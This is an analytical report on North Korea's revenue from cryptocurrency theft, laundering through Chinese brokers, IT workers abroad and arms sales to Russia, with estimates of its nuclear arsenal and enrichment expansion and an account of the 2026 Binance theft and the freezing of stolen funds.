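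The launderers usually begin by swapping any tokens that an issuer could freeze into ether or bitcoin. They often send coins through mixers, which pool many people's coins and pay them out again so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. They also move the money between blockchains, and may leave it in unhosted wallets for a while. Near the end they convert it into USDT and pass it to a broker, usually in China. The broker keeps a share and pays the rest in yuan from his own funds, often into a Chinese bank account that the hackers control. The bank therefore sees only a payment between two apparently Chinese customers.

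The MSMT names 18 Chinese banks that North Koreans or their agents have used, including the four largest. The large banks have the most to lose from secondary sanctions, but they cannot drop North Korean customers they do not recognise. The accounts are in the names of Chinese citizens, some of whom lend their accounts, while others may not know that a North Korean is using their identity.

Governments in the MSMT say they have repeatedly given China the names, bank account numbers and, in some cases, photographs of brokers since 2023, and that China did not indicate that it had acted. One of the brokers, Wu Huihui, allegedly converted millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency into yuan for North Korean hackers, and the US Treasury sanctioned him in April 2023.

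These brokers did not depend on North Korean business, so the country's hackers could buy a service that already existed. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered 16.1 billion dollars of cryptocurrency in 2025 for criminals of all kinds. Everything North Korea stole that year would have been about an eighth of that total.

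North Korean hackers cashed out more than 100 million dollars of the Bybit money through a broker in Hong Kong by April 2025. A broker in Russia handled at least 60 million dollars for them, some of it from Bybit. They also used Huione, a Cambodian financial group that American officials linked to at least 37.6 million dollars from several thefts. The Treasury cut Huione off from American banks in October 2025 under section 311, the power it had used against Banco Delta Asia. Cambodia's central bank had already declined to renew the licence of Huione's payments company, but the company kept operating.

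The MSMT says in one place that North Korea had cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025, and in another that it had "likely" done so. The amounts it reports for the Hong Kong and Russian brokers add up to at least 160 million dollars, equal to about 11 percent of the Bybit money, but some of the Russian broker's share came from elsewhere. The evidence that the rest was cashed out is unpublished government information.

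Laundering can fail. In March 2024 a developer who was probably North Korean stole 62.5 million dollars from the online game Munchables, where he worked. The fast services for moving the coins to another blockchain accepted only tiny amounts at a time, and the official route took 14 days. He gave everything back a day later, having turned only 6,220 dollars into usable money. Chainalysis, which analysed the case for the MSMT, thought the thieves knew how to write software but had not planned how to move the money.

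### How much is lost on the way

The MSMT lists the causes of loss as price changes, operating costs, transaction fees and seizures by the police, but gives no overall figure.

Freezes and seizures seem to capture only a few percent of the stolen money. Bybit's chief executive said in April 2025 that about 4 percent of the money stolen from the exchange had been frozen. German and Dutch investigators shut down eXch, a service that North Korean launderers had used, and seized 34 million euros in cryptocurrency. Even if all of that had come from Bybit, it would have been less than 3 percent of the amount stolen.

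Changes in cryptocurrency prices can affect how much the thieves keep more than police action does. Ether, which made up most of the funds stolen from Bybit, lost more than 40 percent of its value between the theft in February and its low in April. The thieves had by then exchanged most of it for bitcoin, which fell less and later recovered, so they may have avoided much of that loss. Brokers' commissions are the largest unknown. A broker who handles money from a famous theft takes a greater risk than one who serves an ordinary fraudster, and can charge more.

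The sums are so large that the exact loss rate matters little. If 10 percent of the 2025 total was lost before it reached North Korea, the country received about 1.8 billion dollars, and if 30 percent was lost, about 1.4 billion. Even if half was lost, it received a billion dollars, more than twice its recorded exports for the year.

### Working abroad under false names

North Korea also earns money from programmers, animators and other IT workers who do real jobs for foreign companies that do not know who they are. MSMT governments found teams of these workers in at least eight countries during 2024 and 2025, years after the UN deadline for sending North Korean workers home.

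The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad in early 2025, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China and 150 to 300 in Russia. Another 450 to 1,200 worked remotely from North Korea. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts had estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were overseas. Part of the difference is a real decline, since China sent home groups of up to a few hundred workers during 2024 and more of the work had moved to North Korea. But the MSMT calls its own numbers conservative, and the gap between the estimates also shows how uncertain outsiders are about the true number.

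The workers use false or borrowed identities, and helpers abroad lend them bank accounts and sometimes computers. A programmer in Laos can then appear to be working from Ukraine. One North Korean in Laos became a senior leader at an American start-up in 2022 and hired other North Koreans for work worth up to $250,000. A colleague earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year.

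Companies that hire through contractors may not know who does their work. Researchers at 38 North examined an unsecured North Korean server and found that animators had worked on series for Amazon and HBO Max. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that Amazon said a studio had hired the subcontractors and that they had no access to Amazon's systems.

The MSMT estimates that IT workers earned North Korea 350 to 800 million dollars in 2024, slightly less than in 2023. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) says the MSMT gives a more concrete sense of the scale of this work. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the MSMT's other numbers. The MSMT puts average earnings at about 10,000 dollars a month, both abroad and in North Korea. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn 174 to 384 million dollars a year,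 and earning 800 million would take about 6,700 workers. Either there are many more workers than the governments could confirm, or the top earners, some of whom make 100,000 dollars a month, raise the average, or the upper estimate is too high.

Managers set monthly quotas, typically at least 10,000 dollars a person. Workers must normally give half their income to the organisation that sent them. After payments to the state, superiors and partners, they may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent.

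The IT workers sometimes steal as well. Fortune (2025) describes large breaches that followed when these workers gained access to confidential information. The MSMT attributes nine of the 2024 thefts to IT workers, but these came to only about 23 million dollars, 2 percent of the year's total. Since late 2024, some dismissed workers have also threatened to publish their former employers' data. The workers' monthly wages matter more to North Korea than these thefts.

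### Did theft pay for half the missiles?

In May 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, said that cryptocurrency theft and other cyber operations paid for about half of North Korea's missile program, according to Lyngaas, in *Half of North Korean missile program funded by cyberattacks and crypto theft*. In July 2022 she had said "up to a third". NK News' *Cybercrime funds half of North Korea’s missile program, US official says* notes that she did not explain the new figure. An expert told NK News that the share might have risen because missiles cost more and other sources of money were drying up, in which case it could grow even if the hackers stole no more than before.

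The figure of 40 percent comes from the Panel of Experts' final report in 2024, which attributed it to an unnamed UN member. According to that member, illicit cyber activity paid for 40 percent of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction. Another unnamed member told the Panel that such activity produced about half of the country's foreign currency income. The Panel published no calculation for either number.

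American officials told a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that cybertheft brought in roughly half of North Korea's foreign currency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts the share for 2024 at about one third, which implies total foreign currency income of about 3.6 billion dollars. Its member governments attribute the fall to North Korea's growing income from Russia, since the amount stolen had risen. They valued the stolen coins at the time of theft and did not subtract losses in laundering. If a fifth of the value was lost that way, the share would be nearer 29 percent.

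Estimates of theft's share of North Korea's foreign currency can be checked roughly against trade and theft data. Estimates of its share of missile funding are much harder to interpret, because nobody has published the missile program's total cost. The missiles North Korea launched in 2022 cost about 565 million dollars by South Korean estimates, and its hackers stole between 1 and 1.7 billion dollars that year, which could have paid for all of the launches. Theft can therefore have funded only half of the program if most of the stolen money went elsewhere, or if the whole program, including factories and research, costs far more than the missiles launched.

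The currency matters as well. Suppose the program costs 600 million dollars a year, with 150 million spent on foreign parts and the rest on wages, steel and electricity at home. If stolen dollars bought all the foreign parts, it would be accurate to say either that theft paid for 25 percent of the program or that it paid for all the imports the program cannot do without.

Investigators can't determine whether theft paid for weapons by tracing the money. They can trace coins to a broker, but the yuan he pays in return isn't recorded on the blockchain, and once it reaches the government it mixes with other revenue. Suppose the state receives a billion dollars from theft and a billion from other sources, and spends 500 million on imports for weapons and the rest on fuel, food and consumer goods. It would be equally accurate to say that theft paid for all of the weapons imports or for none of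 them.

If the thefts stopped, the government would probably cut civilian imports before missile parts, since it has put the military first for decades. In that case, theft helps the weapons program mainly by sparing the government from choosing between the two, and ending the thefts would hurt civilians first. The weapons program would suffer only if the loss was larger than what the government could take from everyone else.

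Stressing the link with missiles helps American officials persuade foreign governments and exchanges to act, but they may be right that the link is close. The hackers' agency and several of the bodies that run IT workers are under UN sanctions for their part in the weapons programs. One firm of IT workers in China belongs to the ministry that manages the Yongbyon nuclear site. According to the MSMT, these organisations spend at least part of their workers' earnings on their own activities, which include weapons production as well as domestic construction and consumer goods.

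### What the money bought

The MSMT does not report any weapon or component that North Korea bought with coins from an identified theft. It describes five deals from 2024 and 2025 in which North Koreans used USDT or meant to, but North Korea was the seller in three of them.

One procurement agent intended to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million in USDT and tried to sell several tonnes of gold for about $300 million. A North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in USDT. North Korea's main arms dealer had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million. The MSMT describes only one deal as completed, a sale of military radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT. The MSMT writes in its summary that officials used stablecoins to trade military equipment and copper, but it gives no details of a copper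 purchase.

In these deals, North Korean arms traders used cryptocurrency instead of bank transfers, which they cannot make, and cash, which they would have to carry across borders. The deals do not show where the USDT came from, though some of it probably came from customers, since the arms traders were accepting it as payment.

Other evidence connects stolen money to weapons buyers less directly. Green Pine, a North Korean arms trader under UN sanctions, had a representative in Cambodia who controlled accounts that held part of the money from the Ronin theft. What he spent it on is not public. Another company, Ryugyong, employs IT workers and answers to the department in charge of missile production. Its staff in China had diagrams for missile guidance circuits and shipping lists for precision bearings, and they tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones. The MSMT judges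 that the workers' earnings "likely partially funded" this buying.

The clearest published example of how North Korea spends criminal income is a modest one. Andariel, a North Korean hacking group that mainly steals military secrets, has extorted ransoms from American hospitals and spends them on its own running costs, such as rented servers. North Korea has also kept some of its money in cryptocurrency. One of its state banks, First Credit Bank, held reserves in dozens of wallets in 2025.

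## 2022 to 2026: Russian trade, the end of UN monitoring and the arsenal today

When the Security Council last tightened sanctions, in December 2017, it promised to cut North Korea's oil further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched several in early 2022. That May the United States proposed lowering the yearly cap on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million, and the cap on refined products from 500,000 to 375,000. Russia and China vetoed the proposal, though the other thirteen members voted for it. Neither country had vetoed sanctions on North Korea before. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, and by late 2023 it was importing large numbers of North Korean shells.

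### Shells, missiles and soldiers

American officials said North Korea first sold rockets and missiles to Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, in November 2022. Large shipments to Russia began in the late summer of 2023, according to a study by Lim Soo Ho of South Korea's state-funded Institute for National Security Strategy, which The Insider described in *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion*. Kim Jong Un met President Vladimir Putin in Russia that September. In June 2024 they signed a treaty in which each country promises military help if the other is attacked.

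In a 2025 study, Olena Guseinova of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul estimated that North Korea had sent Russia 5.7 to 6.7 million artillery shells, more than a million mortar shells, at least 650,000 rockets, several hundred guns and launchers, and up to 248 ballistic missiles. She drew on intelligence reports, leaked documents, press articles and Russian Telegram channels. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Billions for Moscow, Peanuts for Pyongyang* summarises the study. Every shipment broke the UN ban on North Korean arms sales, which Russia had voted for in 2009.

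North Korea also began sending soldiers in October 2024, mainly to help Russia retake the part of its Kursk region that Ukraine had occupied. INSS counts more than 20,000 troops in at least four deployments, while Guseinova puts the number at about 15,000. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that more than 6,000 had been killed or wounded, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How North Korea Has Bolstered Russia’s War in Ukraine*. In June 2025 Kim reportedly agreed to send another 5,000 construction workers and 1,000 combat engineers, although the UN Security Council had ordered governments to send North Korean workers home by 2019.

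### What Russia paid

Estimates of what North Korea's help to Russia was worth run from less than 2 billion dollars to more than 14 billion. Guseinova's first study, in October 2024, valued the arms at 1.7 to 5.5 billion, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *new ties between north korea and russia*. Her second valued arms and troops together at up to 9.8 billion. The INSS estimate is 7.67 to 14.4 billion for August 2023 to December 2025, according to Babel's *North Korea could have earned up to $14.4 billion from Russiaʼs war*. The later studies cover more shipments, but much of the spread probably comes from different price assumptions, because outsiders do not know what Russia agreed to pay for a shell. Six million shells would be worth 1.8 billion dollars at 300 dollars each and 6 billion at 1,000.

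These figures measure what North Korea supplied, but news reports often treat them as what it received. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Has Reaped $13Bln From Military Aid to Russia* (2026) cites a South Korean intelligence estimate of 13 billion dollars over three years, which falls inside the INSS range and may well come from the same study. But INSS also found that North Korea had so far received only 4 to 19.6 percent of the expected revenue. The low percentage probably applies to the high estimate and the high percentage to the low one, which would mean North Korea had received about 0.6 to 1.5 billion dollars. Guseinova similarly estimates that Russia had paid at most 1.2 billion dollars, mainly in food and oil, along with a few air defence systems, GPS jammers and possibly fighter aircraft.

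INSS explains the gap by arguing that Russia paid mainly in sensitive military technology. Guseinova found no evidence that Russia had directly helped modernise North Korea's technology, and suspects that Moscow pays slowly to keep the country dependent. Either explanation could be right, because satellite images show trains and tankers but not the transfer of technical drawings or an engineer's advice. The visible results are mixed. North Korea's new destroyers carry a Russian air defence system but probably lack working engines, and its satellite program has suffered setbacks since a successful launch in November 2023.

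The two sides also disagree about cash. Guseinova saw no inflow of foreign currency in the economic data. An inflow of dollars should have supported the North Korean won, which has instead lost much of its value since January 2024. If Russia did transfer money, she thinks it went through sanctioned banks and stayed in the Russian financial system, where North Korea's elite could spend it only on Russian goods. The Bank of Korea has reported a sharp rise in foreign currency earnings from the troops. The won's fall does not rule this out, since the government could spend dollars abroad without ever selling them at home.

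Oil shipments are easier to count because satellites can photograph the tankers. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated that Russia had supplied more than a million barrels between March and November 2024, at least twice the UN's yearly cap on refined products. At 100 dollars a barrel, that would be worth only about 100 million dollars.

### Russian income beside stolen money

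The table sets the estimates side by side, in billions of dollars.

| Source of income | Period | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2024 | 1.19–1.34 | Value at the time of theft, before laundering losses |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2025 | about 2 | The same; one theft was most of the total |
| IT workers | 2024 | 0.35–0.8 | The confirmed number of workers implies less than 0.4 |
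| Recorded goods exports | 2025 | 0.47 | Leaves out arms and smuggling |
| Arms and troops for Russia, value supplied | August 2023 to December 2025 | 7.67–14.4 (INSS); up to 9.8 (Guseinova, to 2025) | Unknown prices; much of it perhaps unpaid |
| Russian payments that outsiders can trace | The same | about 0.6–1.5 (from INSS percentages); at most 1.2 (Guseinova) | Leaves out technology and hidden transfers |
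| Troops alone (included in value supplied) | October 2024 to December 2025 | about 0.62 | Assumes Russia pays wages and death compensation in full |

North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency worth 3.2 to 3.4 billion dollars in 2024 and 2025 combined, at least twice what either study could trace from Russia over a slightly longer period. But if Russia eventually pays for everything it has received, the arms trade will have earned North Korea far more than theft.

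The MSMT's figures suggest that Russia pays North Korea more than outsiders can trace. The MSMT estimates that theft provided a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, which implies that about 2.4 billion dollars came from other sources. IT workers and recorded exports would account for at most 1.3 billion of that, leaving at least a billion from Russia, smuggled coal and other workers abroad. The governments in the MSMT may know of payments that Guseinova could not see, or they may be counting Russian goods as currency.

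Brokers turn stolen cryptocurrency into yuan, which North Korea can spend on machine parts in China. Payment in Russian fuel and flour helps it buy parts only indirectly, by freeing currency it would otherwise have spent on those goods.

Income from Russia may also end sooner, because Russia would need far fewer shells if the war in Ukraine ended. The Soviet Union accounted for 53.3 percent of North Korea's foreign trade in 1990, according to *Strategic Opportunism*, a study from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. That trade collapsed over the following decade, partly because Moscow stopped selling energy at preferential prices. Chatham House's *North Korea's military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (2026) describes a more lasting relationship that has gone well beyond arms sales. The first road bridge between the two countries opened in September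 2026, the week the paper was published.

### The veto that closed the Panel

The Security Council had to renew the Panel of Experts' mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves, and when it did not get one, it vetoed the Panel's renewal on 28 March. China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted in favour. The Panel, which had been investigating arms shipments to Russia, closed at the end of April. In its last weeks, its experts examined debris from a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January and identified it as North Korean.

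The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, and Russia or China can veto any attempt to tighten them. The Council has therefore been unable to change the sanctions since 2022, and their effect depends on how far each government chooses to enforce them.

The MSMT's eleven members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and five European countries. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the military trade with Russia, and its second, in October, covered hacking and IT workers. The Panel's eight experts had included a Chinese and a Russian, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the Panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. No MSMT member has a reason to do that, which helps explain how the MSMT could name 18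 Chinese banks.

But countries outside the MSMT have no obligation to cooperate with it, whereas UN resolutions urged every state to answer the Panel's questions and let it examine seized cargo. Only the Council's sanctions committee can add a name to the UN list, which binds all members. The committee still exists, but it decides by consensus, so Russia or China can block any new name. In practice, the MSMT's findings lead to sanctions by its own members, who were already the strictest enforcers. Governments that do not want to act can dismiss its reports as the work of America and its allies.

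### China's position

China has departed from the sanctions less openly than Russia. It abstained in 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts, and it has not openly bought North Korean arms. But it accounts for well over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so only China could cut off most of the country's imports. Chinese brokers and banks also handle much of the money laundering described in the previous section.

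China's government has also stopped publicly pressing North Korea to disarm. In September 2025 Kim stood beside President Xi Jinping and Putin at a military parade in Beijing. Two months later, China left its usual call for a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons out of a policy paper on arms control. Xi visited North Korea in June 2026, seven years after his previous trip.

China may still want North Korea to disarm but have concluded that saying so achieves nothing. It also has a reason to compete for influence now that Russia supports North Korea too. Either way, Kim has less reason to fear punishment for new nuclear work than he did in 2017, when China voted for every round of sanctions.

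### How analysts count warheads

The most widely cited estimate of the arsenal comes from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In its chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90, including those 60. Nobody outside North Korea has seen the warheads, so the estimate of their number is based on how much fissile material the country is thought to have.

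North Korea's plutonium stock is easier to estimate than its uranium stock. In 2008 it reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium. Analysts add what its reactor could have produced since, using satellite images and other evidence to judge when it ran and when workers unloaded its fuel, and subtract what the nuclear tests used. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates the stock at about 40 kilograms in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. That is enough for six or seven bombs at 6 kilograms each.

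Uranium stocks are much harder to estimate than plutonium because centrifuges leave few outward signs, so analysts guess how many North Korea has, how well they work and how many years they have run. The same appendix gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. At 25 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for 13 to 74 bombs. Adding the plutonium brings the total to roughly 20 to 80.

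SIPRI's "at least 90" is therefore above the top of this range. North Korea has produced more uranium since, and its designs may need less than 25 kilograms. At 15 kilograms a bomb, the upper uranium figure would be enough for 124 bombs. An estimate of 90 is reasonable if the centrifuges have worked well, but the published ranges don't support "at least".

The number of assembled warheads also depends on a judgement about how much of the material North Korea has turned into weapons. A year earlier, SIPRI had estimated about 50 warheads and material for up to 40 more. The total was about 90 in both years, so the rise from 50 to 60 warheads mostly reflects a changed judgement about how many are finished. Kristensen and Korda think nearly all are lower-yield fission bombs and only a few are thermonuclear, the far more powerful type that North Korea claimed to have tested in 2017.

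### Missiles tested and shown

Kristensen and Korda list four types of intercontinental missile as operational. The Hwasong-15 and Hwasong-17 burn liquid fuel, while the newer Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19, first shown in 2023 and 2024, use solid fuel. Kristensen and Korda found no public evidence that North Korea has produced a working warhead for any of these missiles. It is also unproven whether a warhead would survive re-entry.

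North Korea launched no intercontinental missile in 2025. It tested shorter-range weapons, including an intermediate-range missile in January with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and steers towards the target to evade missile defences. In September it ground-tested a more powerful solid-fuel engine. In October it paraded a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20, before guests including China's premier and the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev. It had not flight-tested the Hwasong-20 by January 2026, when it resumed launching shorter-range missiles.

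The larger missiles may be meant to carry several warheads that separate and hit different targets. North Korea said it had successfully tested part of such a system in June 2024, but South Korean officials called the test a failure. Kristensen and Korda judge that North Korea had not deployed multiple warheads and would almost certainly need more flight tests first. If it does deploy them, each missile will need several warheads, which gives the government a reason to want much more fissile material.

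### The new enrichment halls

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. It identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon in a report dated 28 August 2026, by matching state media photographs of Kim's visit in June with satellite images taken during construction. The photographs show centrifuges on two floors, and the building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). The IAEA also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had been running since January.

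The original Yongbyon plant has grown to 12 cascades, and Kangson has an estimated 24, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). A full second plant would raise the total from 36 to 64. The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run.

On 18 November Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, reported another extension, this time to the original plant. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that construction began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October. The completed exterior does not show that there are centrifuges inside. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment plants, more than the IAEA has publicly identified.

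The SIPRI yearbook puts the original plant's capacity at 8,000 to 16,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200. By a rough calculation, if all 64 cascades performed like the 12 in the original plant, they could produce about 210 to 430 kilograms a year, enough for 9 to 17 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The 36 older cascades alone could produce enough for about 5 to 10. These are upper limits, because they assume that every cascade runs all year and makes only weapons-grade uranium.

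Plutonium production also continues, on a smaller scale. Grossi said that the old reactor was probably still running and that a newer light-water reactor had been operating since April, according to Head Topics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026).

When Grossi made his November statement, President Trump was in Asia for a summit and saying he wanted to meet Kim. North Korea had not responded. Kim has said he would return to talks if Washington dropped its "hostile policy" and respected his country's status as a nuclear state. Outside experts think he wants that recognition so he can demand an end to the UN sanctions.

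Money is unlikely to limit the new halls. KIDA, the South Korean defence institute, estimated that North Korea's earlier centrifuges and enrichment plant cost 200 to 400 million dollars in total. Even if the expansion cost twice as much, the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 would have covered it more than twice over, after any reasonable loss in laundering.

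## October to December 2026: the Binance theft and how much was stopped

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. That was more than four times the Bybit theft, and about three times what North Korea stole in the whole of 2025. By the next day, companies had frozen more than two fifths of it, so North Korea will eventually be able to spend much less than was stolen.

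Most of the coins left in about 20 minutes, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by TRM Labs, an American company that traces blockchain payments. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* summarises the account Binance published on 3 November. The hackers had spent months working their way through Binance engineers' computers, using a tampered software tool and a fake job interview, until they could move coins out of the exchange's wallets. Binance noticed the theft that evening and stopped withdrawals, but the hackers were still taking coins nearly four hours after they began. Binance said it had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

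The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days after the theft, in an alert that did not give its evidence. Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic, another tracing company, had already found blockchain links between the Binance money and earlier North Korean thefts, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). These links are not conclusive alone, because different thieves can use the same launderers, but the use of a fake recruiter also fits TraderTraitor's earlier methods. North Korea denied any part in the theft. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation "a grave political provocation", according to Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*.

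### The new totals

Other large thefts came before the Binance theft in 2026. On 18 April hackers took about 290 million dollars from KelpDAO, an online investment service. LayerZero, a company whose servers the hackers had broken into, said the signs pointed to North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers suspected of $382m crypto heist* (2026). The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. In September the exchange Bitget lost more than 380 million dollars. Its chief executive said the attack closely matched North Korean patterns, and analysts found connections to wallets from earlier thefts.

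TRM Labs estimates that North Korea stole 7.4 billion dollars in 2026. The Binance theft accounts for 6.36 billion of that, and the KelpDAO and Bitget thefts for roughly 670 million. The rest presumably came from other thefts, such as the one from the trading platform Drift. By TRM's count, North Korea took 85 percent of the value that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency industry worldwide in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2020.

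TRM's and Chainalysis's long-run totals differ by more than a billion dollars. TRM counts 12.8 billion dollars in 100 thefts since 2017, which implies about 5.4 billion by the end of 2025. Chainalysis had counted 6.75 billion by then, and adding TRM's figure for 2026 would bring its total to about 14.2 billion. The two companies probably disagree about which of the older thefts were North Korean.

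Some smaller thefts come to light late. On 12 November the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disrupted a separate North Korean campaign, called FaceStealer, that had taken more than 400 million dollars over 18 months. The hackers invited people to online meetings that used recorded and AI-generated video, then persuaded them to install a "fix" for a technical fault. The FBI seized more than 900 webcam recordings of victims. Nobody has published how much of this money the yearly totals already included.

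### Where the money went

The most detailed public accounts of the Binance money come from TRM Labs and Elliptic. The table gives their figures in billions of dollars.

| Date | Source | Stolen | Frozen or seized | Still in wallets linked to the theft | In neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | TRM Labs | 6.36 | nearly 2.7 | 2.4, in assets with no issuer | about 1.3 |
| 6 November | Elliptic | 6.43 | 2.85 | 3.11 | about 0.47 |
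| 20 November | Elliptic | 6.43 | 2.85 | about 2.35 | about 1.2 |

The last column is the difference between the others. TRM's early figures leave 1.3 billion dollars unexplained, but they may cover only part of what the thieves held, since Elliptic found 3.11 billion in linked wallets a week later. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) notes that even Elliptic's figures leave about 470 million missing, and that falling prices, cash sales or both could explain the gap. Elliptic thought the thieves had turned only a "negligible amount" into cash.

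Two weeks later the sum outside both groups had grown again, because about 760 million dollars' worth had left the linked wallets or lost value. Elliptic followed some of it into CoinJoin, which merges several bitcoin users' payments into one transaction so that outsiders cannot match senders with recipients. It had traced about 10 million dollars into CoinJoin by 9 November and at least 247 million by 20 November. Nearly all of these transactions went through a coordinator known only as Kruw, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. The activity increasingly fell within certain hours of the day. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, thought this might mean the hackers were handing the coins to launderers in China, but said the timing was not conclusive. He still saw little evidence that anyone had sold the coins for cash.

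Nobody has published a full account of the remaining billion or so. The hackers may still hold some of it in wallets that Elliptic has not identified, and some may already belong to brokers.

Elliptic counted more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions by 20 November. At one stage the hackers were creating a new wallet every 30 seconds. Elliptic found only ordinary automated software behind the laundering, although its speed had led to speculation that AI agents were doing it.

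### Who could freeze the coins

Issuers could freeze much more of the Binance money than of the Bybit money because more of it was in stablecoins. Most of the Bybit money was ether, which has no issuer, and companies froze only about 3 percent of it. At Binance, 54 percent of the stolen value, about 3.5 billion dollars, was in stablecoins. The thieves hurried to swap these for other coins, and exchanged about 786 million dollars' worth before the issuers blocked the rest. These figures are Elliptic's, as reported in Ukrainian by Voice of America in *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. Subtracting the swapped coins leaves about 2.7 billion dollars, almost exactly the amount that companies froze at first.

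The stablecoin issuers that froze funds included Tether, Circle (the American company behind USDC), Ripple, and World Liberty Financial, a venture backed by President Trump's family. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, also took part. Its Security Council, a small group with emergency powers, can intervene in the network's software, so even some networks without a company in charge have people who can stop a thief.

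Most of the other 46 percent of the stolen value, nearly 3 billion dollars, could not have been frozen however fast anyone acted. It included 1.48 billion dollars in bitcoin and about 276 million in XRP, a coin that Ripple helped create but cannot freeze. Faster action by issuers could have saved at most the 786 million dollars that the thieves swapped in time to avoid a freeze, so the choice of coins in Binance's wallets accounted for nearly four times as much of the loss as the delay did.

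How much of the stolen stablecoins could be frozen still depended on speed. The thieves took about 628 million dollars on Tron, a blockchain that carries much of the world's USDT, and Tether froze 378.7 million USDT there. The thieves laundered 242 million of the remaining 249 million or so within two days, according to SomaXBT, an analyst who tracks blockchain payments. The Secret Service said its investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds "within minutes of the hack". Issuers could not have left the decision to a court, because the thieves could move the money much faster than a judge could rule.

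Thieves who expect a freeze may take bitcoin and ether first next time, or prepare their swaps before the theft. Exchanges could keep more of their reserves in stablecoins, but their choice is limited because they hold whatever coins their customers own.

### The argument over THORChain

The hackers used services such as THORChain to move money from one blockchain to another without an exchange that checks customers' identities. THORChain's independent operators, called THORNode operators, jointly run pools of coins on several blockchains. A user sends in one coin and receives another from the pool without opening an account. After the Binance theft, the FBI asked these operators and other services to block transactions tied to the stolen money, and published 628 addresses.

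The published figures for what passed through THORChain cover different coins and dates. SomaXBT traced about 44 million dollars from Tron in the first two days, and Elliptic traced roughly 50 million in XRP by 6 November. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site and the weakest of the three sources, reported in *U.S. DOJ Files To Recover $1.1 Billion In USDC* that the thieves had also sent more than 136 million in ether by 23 November. These add up to about 230 million dollars, though some money may have passed through twice and been counted both times. The full amount is probably higher, because the thieves went on selling XRP after 6 November.

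THORChain had already rejected a similar request in September, from Bitget and the security company SlowMist, to refuse the money stolen from Bitget. Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack* reports that THORChain called itself "decentralized and permissionless", like Bitcoin or Ethereum, and said nobody expected those networks to halt when stolen money passed through them. After the Binance theft, Chad Barraford, one of THORChain's founders, added that its operators know nothing that investigators cannot already see in public records, in real time and without a subpoena. He did not say whether they would block the FBI's addresses.

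Barraford's point about public records does not answer the FBI, which could already see the money and wanted the operators to stop it. In its September appeal over the Bitget money, SlowMist had argued that decentralisation "should not become a blanket excuse when dealing with known stolen funds". THORChain's operators clearly can stop trading. Critics noted that they had halted it in May, when a hacker stole about 10 million dollars from THORChain itself. They paused it again on 31 October because of a technical fault, and the pause briefly kept the Binance thieves from using most of THORChain's connections.

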